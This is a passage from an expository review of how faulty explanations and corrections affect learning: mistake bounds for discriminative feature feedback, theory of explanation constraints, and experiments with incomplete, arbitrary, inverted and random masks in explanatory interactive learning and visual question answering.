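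### Cheaper protection

Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, avoids this penalty by dropping the counting. Her algorithm, SR-DFF, adopts every feature immediately and deletes a rule once it has *m* conditions. An exception can start one bad rule or corrupt one good rule, but not both, and the affected rule makes at most *m* mistakes before the learner deletes it. The bound for *k* exceptions is *m*(*m* − 1) + *mk*, which gives 140 mistakes for five exceptions whether or not they agree. Learning from a wrong correction and later deleting the rule therefore gives a smaller bound than requiring several examples to support every correction. The large penalty for coordinated errors came from RobustDFF's bound, not from the learning problem.

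Sabato also gives a randomised algorithm for the case where every component has its own label. If a sound example falls outside all the rules, the learner can tell from its label which rule should have covered it, and can remove one wrong condition instead of the whole rule. The expected number of mistakes is at most 2*m*(*m* − 1) + 6*k*, so each additional exception raises this bound by 6, however many components there are. In 2022, it was an open problem whether any algorithm could keep the number of additional mistakes per exception constant when components share labels.

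The table works out the three bounds for 10 components.

| Exceptions (*k*) | Largest agreeing group (*s*) | RobustDFF | SR-DFF | Own label for each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 5 | 1 | 375 | 140 | 210 |
| 5 | 5 | 915 | 140 | 210 |
| 50 | 1 | 4,200 | 590 | 480 |
| 50 | 50 | 30,660 | 590 | 480 |

SR-DFF requires *m* as an input, but not *k* or *s*. Sabato shows how to remove the need for *m* by trying larger and larger values, but this raises the upper bound on mistakes for five exceptions from 140 to several hundred thousand.

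These bounds hold for any order of examples. If exceptions instead occur at random at a fixed rate, the long-run share of SR-DFF's predictions that are wrong is at most *m* times that rate, so with 10 components and 1% exceptions, up to 10% of predictions could be wrong. Sabato proves that a different algorithm's error rate can get as close as desired to the exception rate itself, here 1%. But that algorithm is not computationally efficient, and its guarantee requires on the order of ten billion examples to come within one percentage point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

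### Wrong explanations compared with wrong labels

All these results depend on the component assumption. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) removes it and allows any set of possible teachers, where a teacher is a labelling plus a feature for every pair of examples with different labels. Removing the assumption made it possible to compare faulty explanations directly with faulty labels.

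Let *d* be the smallest mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee when the teacher is perfect. If the learner gets only labels and *k* of them are wrong, the best possible bound is *k* plus a term of order √(*kd*) + *d*. With feature feedback and *k* faulty rounds, the best bound that holds for all problems is about (*k* + 1)*d*. For *d* = 10 and *k* = 100, the label bound is 100 plus a constant times 42, while the best guarantee for the hardest feature-feedback problem is between 908 and 1,110 mistakes.

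The upper limit comes from running the best algorithm for a perfect teacher and restarting it from scratch whenever it makes more than *d* mistakes. With a perfect teacher, it would never make that many, so each restart means that at least one round since the last start was faulty.

The lower limit comes from a problem built on secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into parts so that *d* parts reveal it and *d* − 1 parts reveal nothing. Each time the learner wrongly cites a given example, the teacher responds with a feature that is one part of a secret identifying the true labelling. In a faulty round, the teacher gives an example the wrong label. If the learner later cites that example, the features it receives are useless, but it can't tell until it has made *d* mistakes, so each faulty round can add about *d* mistakes.

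This also rules out a general no-regret algorithm, one whose rate of mistakes beyond the faulty rounds shrinks towards zero over time. For *d* = 10, the lower bound implies that an adversary can make the learner wrong in about 22% of all rounds if one round in 40 is faulty. The random-stream result is consistent with this bound because it assumes components and examples that arrive at random.

Few real problems are likely to resemble secret sharing, and the penalty is smaller in other problems. In the component model, *d* is on the order of *m*², and SR-DFF makes only about *m* mistakes per exception. If the features carry no information beyond the label, the label bound applies.

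An explanation that carries more information than a label can do more damage when it is wrong, but learning from sometimes faulty explanations can still work far better than learning from perfect labels. Bar Oz and colleagues describe a problem in which the examples are infinite strings of binary digits and the label is the digit at one unknown position. An adversary can force a learner that sees only labels to keep making mistakes forever. With correct feature feedback, the first mistake reveals the position, so *d* is 1. With *k* faulty rounds, the restart strategy then makes at most 2*k* + 1 mistakes.

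The worst case also depends on whether the adversary is oblivious, fixing the errors in advance, or adaptive, reacting to the learner's earlier choices. In label-only learning, both can force the same number of mistakes. Iverson, Lechner and Sabato (2026), in *On the Importance of Randomization in Discriminative Feature Feedback*, prove that the numbers can differ significantly with feature feedback. They also show that randomised learners can beat deterministic ones by an unlimited factor, and that in such a case the bound for a faulty teacher need not depend on *d*. The penalty of *d* mistakes per faulty round therefore does not always apply, and a designer might reduce it by making the learner's choices less predictable.

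### Explanations that narrow the set of models

Another line of theory is closer to right-for-the-right-reasons training. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) treats a correction as a constraint on the model's explanation, for example that the input gradient should be near zero in a marked region. A loss measures how much a model violates the constraint on each input, and training considers only models whose average violation is at most a tolerance τ.

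The benefit comes from having fewer models to choose from. A large set of models probably contains some that fit the training labels by luck, and a smaller set contains fewer of these. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the trained model *h* on new data satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon})\;+\;2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\tau+\varepsilon})\;+\;2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

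Here *n* is the number of labelled examples, and ε allows for having explanations for only a sample of inputs. The first term is the lowest error of any model that meets the constraint with tolerance τ − ε. The second is the Rademacher complexity of the allowed set, which measures how well its models can fit random labels. The third reflects chance in the choice of training examples.

The theory does not require correct explanations. Even the best classifier may violate them, and τ sets how much violation is allowed. A smaller τ lowers the second term, but if the explanations are wrong, it can exclude every good model and raise the first term. Only the second term shrinks as labels accumulate, so a correct constraint helps most when labels are scarce, while a wrong one can still do harm however many labels there are.

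For linear models, one can calculate this trade-off. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 784 dimensions and the constraint keeps the model's gradient within 6 degrees of a reference direction. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the complexity term then falls to about a tenth of its usual value, a reduction that would otherwise take roughly a hundred times as many labels. But if the reference is off by 30 degrees, every allowed model is at least 24 degrees from the true direction. Two linear classifiers 24 degrees apart disagree on 24/180 of these inputs, so the error can't fall below 13%.

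The theorem does not show how to choose τ when the noise level in the explanations is unknown, and Pukdee and colleagues leave removing the noise to future work. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) analyses a related problem, in which an agent learns from feedback in words. It instead assumes that the feedback, though possibly noisy, is unbiased, meaning that on average it still favors the true hypothesis. Scattered mistakes might satisfy this assumption, but a misunderstanding shared by all annotators, or a deliberate attack, would violate it.

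### Experiments with imperfect gradients

In 2023, Pukdee and colleagues also tested imperfect explanations on two text classification datasets, from YouTube and Yelp. They derived the explanations from weak labellers, which are simple rules that experts write. One rule treats the word "delicious" in a Yelp review as a sign of a positive opinion. Each explanation was the approximate gradient of a single rule, so it covered only a small part of what matters in a text.

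The training method alternates between two steps. The first searches for a model that agrees with the current one on unlabelled data but violates the constraints less. The second trains the current model on the true labels and that other model's predictions. Averaged over 40 runs with 150 explained and 500 unlabelled examples, the method was more accurate than the alternatives for most amounts of labelled data. The alternatives included training on labels alone, a direct penalty similar to RRR, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data. The method also beat a combination of the penalty and self-training, so unlabelled data alone do not explain the gain.

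These results suggest that crude explanations can be useful. They don't show how much the crudeness reduced accuracy, because the researchers compared the models with ones trained by other methods, not with ones trained on better explanations. The researchers also set the tolerance τ to zero, although they regard satisfying the constraints exactly as too strict when explanations are noisy. They enforced the constraints through a penalty with a weight of only 0.01, and this low weight probably protected the models more than the tolerance did.

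A synthetic experiment trained models to reproduce the output of a small two-layer network from a few labelled points and 20 gradients, with varying amounts of random noise added to the gradients. At high noise levels, the direct penalty did poorly, but the alternating method still performed well and beat self-training when labels were scarce. With slight noise, the direct penalty outperformed training on labels alone when there were few labels and matched it when there were enough. Because the noise was random, the experiment did not test gradients that were all wrong in the same direction.

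### Distance from deep networks trained on masks

None of these bounds applies to a deep network trained on faulty masks. Pukdee and colleagues prove results for specific kinds of model, but none deeper than a two-layer network. Their two-layer result requires the constraint to hold at almost every possible input, and the constraint improves on the standard bound only if τ is below two-thirds of the average weight per hidden unit. Masks, however, exist only for the training images, so any conclusion about new images depends on assuming that the relation between an image and its correct mask is simple enough to learn from the sample. Pukdee and colleagues discuss this for the digit images of Ross and colleagues, where no formula specifies which pixels are background.

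Both lines of theory also measure error on data like the training data. Under the generalisation bound, a correct mask that forbids a shortcut that works on such data therefore appears to exclude the best model. Ordinary validation data has the same problem. Neither theory bounds the loss of accuracy on shifted data.

Another limitation of discriminative feature feedback is that the teacher responds only to wrong labels. A learner that classifies DecoyMNIST digits by the shade of the grey square would make no mistakes on the training images, so it would receive no corrections. In explanatory interactive learning, the teacher can correct such a learner even when its labels are right.

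Human teachers may also break the protocol without making a factual error. The proofs assume that the teacher always gives the same feature to distinguish the same two components. If a teacher separated fish from land mammals by "lives in water" one day and "has fins" the next, the theory would need a finer division into components. If that doubled the number of components, *m*, from 10 to 20, SR-DFF's bound with no exceptions would rise from 90 mistakes to 380.

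The feature-feedback algorithms tolerate mistaken corrections because their models consist of separate rules. Each correction changes one rule, which the learner can delete without disturbing the others. In a network trained with RRR, every mask affects shared weights. A developer who discovers a bad mask can remove it from the dataset, but generally has to retrain the network to undo its effect.

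## Experiments that damage the corrections on purpose

Because there are no guarantees for deep networks, researchers have to measure the damage from bad corrections. In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues tested six XIL methods on DecoyMNIST and its clothing-image version, DecoyFMNIST. They gave each method correct, incomplete, arbitrary and empty masks in turn, and trained a small convolutional network five times for each combination.

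Three of the methods are RRR, the squared-distance version of HINT, and counterexamples. The other three penalise importance in a marked region, as RRR does, but measure importance differently:

- RRR-G uses a Grad-CAM map instead of the input gradient.
- RBR combines the input gradient with an influence function, which estimates how changing a training example would change the trained model. This requires second derivatives, and training took 10 to 13 times as long as for the unguided model.
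- CDEP uses contextual decomposition, which works through the network layer by layer and splits its output into a part that comes from the marked region and a part that comes from everything else.

The table shows the difference in shifted accuracy, in percentage points, between a model trained with each kind of mask and the unguided model. The first number is for digits, where the unguided model scored 78.9%, and the second is for clothing, where it scored 58.3%.

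| Method | Arbitrary masks | Empty masks | Incomplete masks | Correct masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 / +1.4 | +1.0 / +1.3 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +19.9 / +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 / +7.9 | +1.8 / +0.5 | +9.5 / +12.4 | +18.5 / +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 / −37.3 | +1.5 / +1.4 | +17.2 / +16.0 | +20.2 / +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 / +12.2 | +3.5 / +6.0 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +18.2 / +18.4 |
| HINT | +4.1 / −3.2 | −0.4 / −2.3 | +17.7 / +21.0 | +17.7 / −0.1 |
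| Counterexamples | +0.3 / −1.2 | +0.2 / −0.4 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +20.0 / +29.4 |

### Incomplete masks

An incomplete mask in this experiment covers half of the grey square or, for HINT, half of the digit or garment. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that such masks are nearly as good as correct ones, except with counterexamples. On digits, this is true of RRR, CDEP and HINT, which lost 0.3 points or less, but RRR-G kept only half of its gain. The conclusion holds less well on clothing, where RRR lost 7 points of its gain, RRR-G 8 and RBR 13. Counterexamples kept a third of their gain on digits and an eighth on clothing. No model trained with incomplete masks did worse than the unguided one.

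Strangely, HINT gained 21 points on clothing with masks of half the garment but nothing with masks of the whole garment. A weak reward can't be the only reason, because Friedrich and colleagues used the same λ of 0.1 for both. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may also have contributed. Garments fill much of the frame, so a coarse map that matches the whole garment can spill into all four corners. A half mask sets the target to zero over the other half of the image, including two of the corners. Neither dataset shows the harm that the two-feature model predicted for incomplete reward masks.

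### Arbitrary masks

The arbitrary mask marks a small block at the top or bottom edge and contains no useful information, so ideally it would change nothing. For RRR and counterexamples, the changes were small and no larger than the variation between runs. HINT's average also changed little, but on clothing the standard deviation was 18.2 points, so individual runs must have changed a lot. The block may not be neutral on clothing, since many garments reach the edge of the image.

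RBR lost 22.1 points on digits and 37.3 on clothing, leaving average accuracies of 56.8% and 21.0%. Friedrich and colleagues presume that the training collapsed and the model ended up guessing at random. Guessing gives about 10% accuracy, so this can't have happened in every run.

The standard deviations in the paper's supplement, 39.6 points for digits and 24.5 for clothing, suggest that some runs fell to 10% while the others did better than the unguided model. If two of the five digit runs fell to 10% and the other three reached 88%, the average would be 56.8% and the standard deviation 38 points. If four of the five clothing runs fell to 10% and the fifth reached 65%, the average would be 21.0% and the standard deviation 22 points. The published deviations also seem to include the unguided model's variation of 1.1 and 2.5 points, which would account for nearly all of the remaining difference.

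The arbitrary masks probably triggered an instability that RBR already had. The method needed a λ of 100,000, and Friedrich and colleagues had to cap its explanation loss to stop gradients from exploding. In a separate test, they trained a network on labels alone for 50 epochs before adding the corrections. RBR and CDEP then failed to recover even with correct masks, while the other four methods succeeded. Still, RBR's runs with correct, incomplete and empty masks varied by no more than 4 points in the main experiment, so the arbitrary masks did contribute to the failure. A developer would easily notice this kind of failure, because a network that guesses at random also does badly on ordinary validation data.

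CDEP's problem is harder to notice because arbitrary masks also improved its results. On digits, it gained 17.8 points from arbitrary masks and 18.2 from correct ones. On clothing, arbitrary masks gave it two-thirds of the gain from correct masks. Someone who tested only correct masks would have attributed the whole gain to the masks being correct. Researchers in visual question answering have used random explanations as controls for the same reason.

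The gains with empty masks were much smaller and within the variation between runs, so CDEP needed a marked region, but on digits it hardly mattered which one. The network's shared filters may explain this. With a λ of 1,000,000, penalising the response to a blank block may weaken every filter that responds to uniform patches, such as the grey square. If so, the benefit depends on the kind of shortcut in these datasets and would not carry over to a shortcut such as a watermark.

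Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust to variations in feedback quality, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The arbitrary block avoided both the digit and the square, and the incomplete penalty masks covered nothing outside the square, so none of the penalty masks for digits marked a core feature as irrelevant. They also tried no inverted or malicious masks. Because every mask in a run had the same fault, the results don't show how well correct masks can offset wrong ones.

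### Misplaced, shrunken and enlarged masks

Ghitu and colleagues tested masks that can cover core features. They damaged the masks for their own method, R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons". It minimises

$$L=\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\bigl\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\rVert_2$$

The first term is the prediction loss. In the second, *m* is the mask, which is 1 for each irrelevant pixel, and ξ is a change to the image of size at most ε. Multiplying ξ by the mask confines the change to the irrelevant pixels. The second term therefore penalizes the largest gradient that any allowed change to those pixels can produce.

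Finding this maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so three versions of the method approximate it. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst, Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step, and Cert-R4 calculates an upper limit that no allowed change can exceed. With correct masks on DecoyMNIST, worst-group accuracy was 94.7% for Cert-R4, 85.4% for RRR and 22.4% for the unguided model.

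Ghitu and colleagues then shifted, mispositioned, shrank and dilated the masks on DecoyMNIST and on DecoyDERM, a set of skin images with a coloured patch in one corner. Dilating the masks reduced worst-group accuracy the most, and shrinking them had a minimal effect. Shifting and mispositioning fell in between, and did more harm on DecoyDERM, where the masks are larger.

Dilation is harmful because the enlarged mask penalises core features as well as the whole shortcut. In DecoyMNIST, even a slightly enlarged mask extends into the digit's area, because the digits mostly lie within the central 20 by 20 pixels and the square fills the four-pixel margin in its corner. Displaced masks also leave some or all of the shortcut unmarked. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that strong gradients in the wrongly marked region partly offset this mistake.

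The small effect of shrinking the masks agrees with the results for RRR with incomplete masks on digits. Shared filters can explain the RRR results but not the effect of shrinking, because Ghitu and colleagues used a fully connected network on DecoyMNIST, with one hidden layer and separate weights for each pixel. The gradient of a marked pixel is the sum, over the active hidden units, of the weight into each unit times the weight out of it. Training can reduce this gradient by lowering the outgoing weights of units that respond to the square. That also weakens the response to unmarked pixels of the square that feed the same units, which may be why half a mask is still fairly effective.

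Ghitu and colleagues tested the damaged masks only with R4, so their experiment can't show whether wrong masks do more harm under R4 than under RRR.

### Coarse boxes

Rough annotations look much less harmful in Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. These researchers used photographs from PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two standard collections of everyday scenes, and guided networks with bounding boxes around the objects. To simulate careless annotation, they enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% or 50% during training. They measured how well the explanations still fell on the objects with this score:

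$$\mathrm{EPG}=\frac{\sum_{h,w}M_{hw}\,A^{+}_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w}A^{+}_{hw}}$$

*A*⁺ is the positive part of the importance map at row *h* and column *w*, and *M* is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The score is the share of positive importance inside the box. Their Energy loss is this score with a minus sign, so training raises the share. They compared it with an L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the box and the rescaled map.

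Enlarging the boxes made almost no difference with the Energy loss, but results with the L1 loss became steadily worse as the boxes grew. If a network's map lies entirely on a cat, enlarging the box around the cat leaves the Energy score at 100%, so the loss doesn't push the map to change. The L1 loss penalizes every point in the box that has less than full importance, so a larger box rewards the network for using the background around the cat. The squared-distance reward in the two-feature model has the same weakness.

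This is consistent with the finding that dilation does the most harm, because the boxes of Rao and colleagues mark what is relevant, whereas the masks of Ghitu and colleagues mark what is irrelevant. Enlarging a box leaves more background unpenalised, as shrinking an irrelevance mask does. In both experiments, leaving some irrelevant material unpenalised did little harm compared with penalising core features. An annotator who is unsure where an object ends should therefore draw a relevance box too large or an irrelevance mask too small.

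Rao and colleagues judged coarse boxes by where the explanations fell on test photographs similar to the training ones. They did not test whether a model trained with enlarged boxes still classifies well after the background changes, so the evidence on coarse boxes is weaker in that respect.

### How few masks can change a model

Friedrich and colleagues found that RRR needed masks on only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to overcome the grey square, and that counterexamples needed considerably more. With 25 annotated photographs, 1% of the VOC training set, Rao and colleagues raised the share of importance inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell by 0.3 points.

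RRR was much less efficient in other experiments. Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of images with masks, so that the decay couldn't hide the effect of missing masks. RRR's worst-group accuracy on DecoyMNIST then fell quickly as masks became scarcer. The type of network probably explains part of the difference. A convolutional network can apply what it learns from a square in one corner to the other three, but a fully connected one has to learn about each corner separately.

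In the same test, Cert-R4 kept its worst-group accuracy as long as it had some masks. Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritize the quality of masks over their quantity, which makes sense for R4, but quantity also mattered greatly for RRR on a fully connected network.

If a few dozen correct masks can change what a network uses, a few dozen wrong ones might too.

### Masks that point at the shortcut

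Rao and colleagues came close to testing this, although they did not present their experiment as a test of wrong corrections. They used Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, but in the test images, half of the birds of each kind appear on the other background. They first trained networks to classify the birds, with boxes around the birds on a random 1% of the images. They then trained networks to classify the background instead, with masks that marked everything outside the box as relevant.

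Because bird and background always match in training, both tasks have the same images and labels and differ only in their masks. A network trained for the reversed task is therefore also a bird classifier trained with inverted corrections. Its published scores show how well it would do on birds, because when a waterbird appears on land, recognising the background means getting the bird wrong.

Without masks, the network classified 43.4% of waterbirds on land correctly. Boxes around the birds raised this to 56.1% with the Energy loss. In the reversed task, the network classified the background of these images correctly 62.8% of the time, so as a bird classifier it would have scored 37.2%. Inverted masks on 1% of the images therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and correct ones raised it by about 13. With the L1 loss, the inverted masks lowered accuracy by about 2 points, which is within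 the variation between the four runs.

The two-feature model showed the same asymmetry. Neither this experiment nor the DecoyMNIST experiments included a network that starts out using the core feature, where the loss could be larger.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, proposed a method that might be easier to steer towards a shortcut. It alternates between two stages:

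1. Train the whole network on the labels in the usual way.
2. Blank out everything outside the region that the explanation marks, and compute the network's internal features for what remains. Then adjust an extra layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the masked one.

In one experiment, the task was to tell simple drawings of foxes and cats apart by head shape. Tao and Shokri added a square to the top left corner of the fox drawings and the top right corner of the cat drawings, then tested on drawings without squares. With 50 to 1,000 training images, their method scored 70% to 73%, compared with 57% to 62% for training on labels alone.

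The explanations always marked the head, so this shows that correct explanations can overcome a shortcut, but not that wrong ones can create one. But the procedure doesn't check whether an explanation marks the head or the square. If the explanations marked the squares, the second stage would train the extra layer to keep the square's features and drop the head's. The first stage would not counteract this, because the squares predict the training labels perfectly. It would probably do more to counteract explanations that marked a blank area, whose features can't predict the labels.

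### Losses that occur with correct masks

We can attribute a drop in accuracy to faulty masks only if we know how much correct masks would have lowered it. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, measured this on clothing images with decoy squares. Their unguided network scored 87.7%, so the squares did little harm. Accurate masks of the squares lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and accurate masks of the garments by 2.5. In a second version of the dataset, where the position of the square depends on the class, the losses were 1.8 and 3.5 points.

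The explanations improved in the meantime. In the first version of the dataset, Hagos and colleagues found that the overlap between explanation and garment, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.27 to 0.65 with masks of the squares and to 0.44 with masks of the garments. A loss of two or three points on such data is therefore not evidence that the annotators made mistakes.

Performance can drop further when the training set is small. Tao and Shokri also ran a gradient penalty based on RRR on their datasets with added squares. It scored below training on labels alone in five of eight settings. The largest drop, from 69.4% to 60.0%, came with 50 training images of triangles that point up or down. They argue that the prediction loss and the explanation loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, so that training gets stuck in a poor solution.

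The form of the explanations may have added to the problem. The explanations for the triangles marked only the tip and part of the base. If the penalty applies to everything else, it also covers the sloping sides, which indicate the direction just as well. A correct but minimal explanation then produces a mask that is too broad. The same could happen whenever software treats everything a user did not highlight as irrelevant.

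Faults in the masks can't by themselves explain why RRR lowered average accuracy on the skin lesion photographs of ISIC. Only the benign photographs with coloured patches have masks, and Ghitu and colleagues describe the masks as noisy. But with the same masks, Rand-R4 raised the average from 82.0% to 87.3% and reached 78.2% on the worst group.

Ghitu and colleagues looked for the cause by calculating how much the input gradient could change when the pixels change slightly. For the unguided network, the limit was 0.42 for pixels in the masked region and 0.45 for the rest. After RRR training, both limits were about 0.002. RRR had made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch, so it learned poorly from both. Heo and colleagues had found the same loss of sensitivity on their version of DecoyMNIST, where the masks were perfect.

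### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

A mask can mark one shortcut correctly and still be incomplete if the data contain another that nobody has marked. Suppose we add a second shortcut to the two-feature model, with the same noise variance as the first (0.25), and every mask marks only the first, with λ = 10.

| | Unguided | First shortcut marked |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the core feature | 0.10 | 0.16 |
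| Weight on the first shortcut | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Weight on the second shortcut | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy when only the first shortcut is random | 81% | 99% |
| Accuracy when only the second shortcut is random | 81% | 54% |
| Accuracy when both shortcuts point to the wrong class | 1% | 8% |

Most of the weight moves to the second shortcut, because it is a cleaner signal than the core feature. A developer who tested only for the first shortcut would see accuracy rise from 81% to 99% and might consider the problem solved. The worst-group accuracy in the last row also improves, even though the model now relies more on the shortcut that nobody marked.

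Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built an image dataset called UrbanCars to measure this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture has an urban or country background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of images, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25% of images. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

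Li and colleagues compare accuracy on data like the training set with accuracy on images where only the background is unusual, images where only the object is unusual, and images where both are, so they can see one gap shrink while another grows. They avoid relying on worst-group accuracy because it mainly reflects the images where both shortcuts are misleading.

They found that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on another. These methods included altering the training images, reweighting the examples and guessing which images contain a shortcut. None of them used corrections to explanations, so the study doesn't measure the effect in XIL. It probably occurs there too, since the calculation above only requires that the marked shortcut become less useful to the model while an unmarked one stays available.

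The same study shows how easily people overlook a shortcut. ImageNet is a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. An annotator who saw only watermarked cartons might think to mark the background or the texture but not the watermark.

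The dark corners that Friedrich and colleagues noticed in their ISIC maps after RRR training could be a case with real explanations. They treat the discovery as a benefit, but RRR might also have increased the network's reliance on the corners. Testing this would require editing the corners out of the test photographs and comparing how much accuracy the network loses before and after RRR training.

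Friedrich and colleagues also compared accuracy on two test sets, and they take the higher scores on the set with patches as a sign that the networks still used the patches to some extent. Both sets contained the same cancerous photographs, but the benign lesions had patches only in the first. The unguided network scored 93.0% on the first set and 88.4% on the second. After RRR training, the scores were 94.2% and 88.1%. The gap grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points, although the wrong-reason score for the patches, measured with input gradients, had fallen by half.

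## Control experiments with random and inverted explanations

When a model improves after training with corrections, the gain may come from the extra loss term rather than the information in the corrections. The term can help by smoothing or disturbing the model, whatever the corrections contain, as CDEP's gain from arbitrary masks suggests. Researchers can separate the two effects by repeating the training with nonsense corrections, such as random importance scores. If these help as much as the human corrections, the gain did not come from what the annotators knew.

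Comparing a model trained on random corrections with the unguided model also shows how much damage a completely careless annotator could do, since such an annotator's corrections would be roughly random.

### Nonsense that helped as much as human corrections

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran this control on models that answer questions about images. They tested HINT and a related method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR; Wu and Mooney, 2019). SCR divides the regions of an image into important and unimportant ones. It penalises the model if an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one does, or if the region that most influences the right answer influences a wrong answer even more.

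Shrestha and colleagues ran their main experiment on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose typical answers differ between training and test. For instance, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common at test. They fine-tuned an already trained model with either human importance scores, inverted scores (1 minus the human score), or one of two kinds of random scores. They repeated the experiment on VQAv2, where the typical answers stay the same. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent, for HINT and then SCR.

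| Importance scores | VQA-CPv2, test | VQA-CPv2, training | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unguided) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 / 49.1 | 73.9 / 75.9 | 61.3 / 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 / 49.2 | 71.2 / 75.7 | 60.3 / 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 / 49.1 | 72.0 / 70.0 | 59.5 / 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1 / 49.2 | 71.9 / 69.6 | 59.4 / 61.5 |

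On the shifted test, every nonsense version scored within 0.2 points of the human version. Shrestha and colleagues checked the differences with Welch's t-tests on the accuracies on 5,000 subsets of the test questions. Every comparison between human, inverted and random scores gave a p-value of 0.3 or more, while comparisons with the unguided model gave p-values near zero. A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equal, but a difference of 0.2 points would hardly matter even if it were real.

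The models were not identical, though. On 8% to 11% of the test questions, either the model trained on human scores or the one trained on nonsense was right, but not both. Between the models trained on the two kinds of random scores, this figure was about 3%. The human scores therefore changed some answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better.

### How nonsense can raise accuracy

Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions. The unguided model got 41.1% of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin, because it had learned to favour "no". HINT reached 65.2% with human scores and about 67% with random ones, and SCR reached 70.3% and 74.7%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss makes the model forget the typical answers of the training set, and that almost any disturbance would do the same. To test this, they replaced the importance scores with a much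 cruder penalty:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0})$$

*P* contains the predicted scores for all possible answers, *A* contains the correct scores, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the right answer's. With λ = 1, a model that minimised this loss perfectly would halve all its scores and still choose the same answers, so the benefit probably comes from the disruption during fine-tuning. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training examples gave 48.9% accuracy on the shifted test without any importance scores. Training accuracy fell to 78.0%, a smaller drop than with HINT or SCR.

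Shrestha and colleagues also treat lower training accuracy as evidence against HINT and SCR, because a model that used the right regions should do well in training too. This is weaker evidence than the random control, since even a perfect correction can lower training accuracy by discouraging a shortcut that works on the training data.

Even inverted scores did no harm, perhaps because the model's shortcut was to guess from the wording of the question. No image region contains that wording, so inverted scores can't steer the model towards it. In the Waterbirds experiment of Rao and colleagues, the shortcut was the background of the picture, and inverted masks lowered accuracy.

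Some harm also does not show in the overall accuracies. On questions that ask for neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human scores, 46.4% with inverted ones and 45.1% with random ones, against 47.2% for the unguided model. Random scores lowered accuracy on these questions by about two points, but raised it so much on yes/no questions that the total did not change. Shrestha and colleagues give no error bars for the separate question types, so the size of this loss is uncertain.

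### Random corrections that did harm

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, ran the random control on a method of their own, VisFIS, and got the opposite result. VisFIS adds four terms to the ordinary loss:

- The sufficiency term asks for the right answer when the model can see only the important objects.
- The uncertainty term asks for a near-even spread over all answers when the model can see only the unimportant objects.
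- The invariance term penalises importance on unimportant objects, much as RRR does.
- The alignment term rewards similarity between the model's importance scores and the human ones.

They tested it on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks, GQA has photographs with questions generated from scene descriptions, and VQA-HAT has photographs with human attention maps. The table gives shifted accuracy in percent with 95% confidence intervals. The first three rows are for the kind of model Shrestha and colleagues used, and the last is for LXMERT, a larger pretrained model.

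| Dataset | Unguided | Human corrections | Random corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 ± 1.0 | 43.8 ± 1.1 | 33.3 ± 1.0 |
| GQA | 31.8 ± 0.6 | 34.9 ± 0.8 | 29.9 ± 0.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 ± 1.1 | 31.2 ± 1.3 | 27.5 ± 1.2 |
| CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT | 73.8 ± 0.7 | 74.8 ± 0.7 | 71.8 ± 1.3 |

Random corrections lowered accuracy in every row. With the smaller model, the loss exceeds the error bars on CLEVR-XAI and GQA. The losses on VQA-HAT and with LXMERT are less certain because the intervals overlap, though only slightly with LXMERT. The gains from human corrections exceed the error bars in the first three rows, but only narrowly on VQA-HAT.

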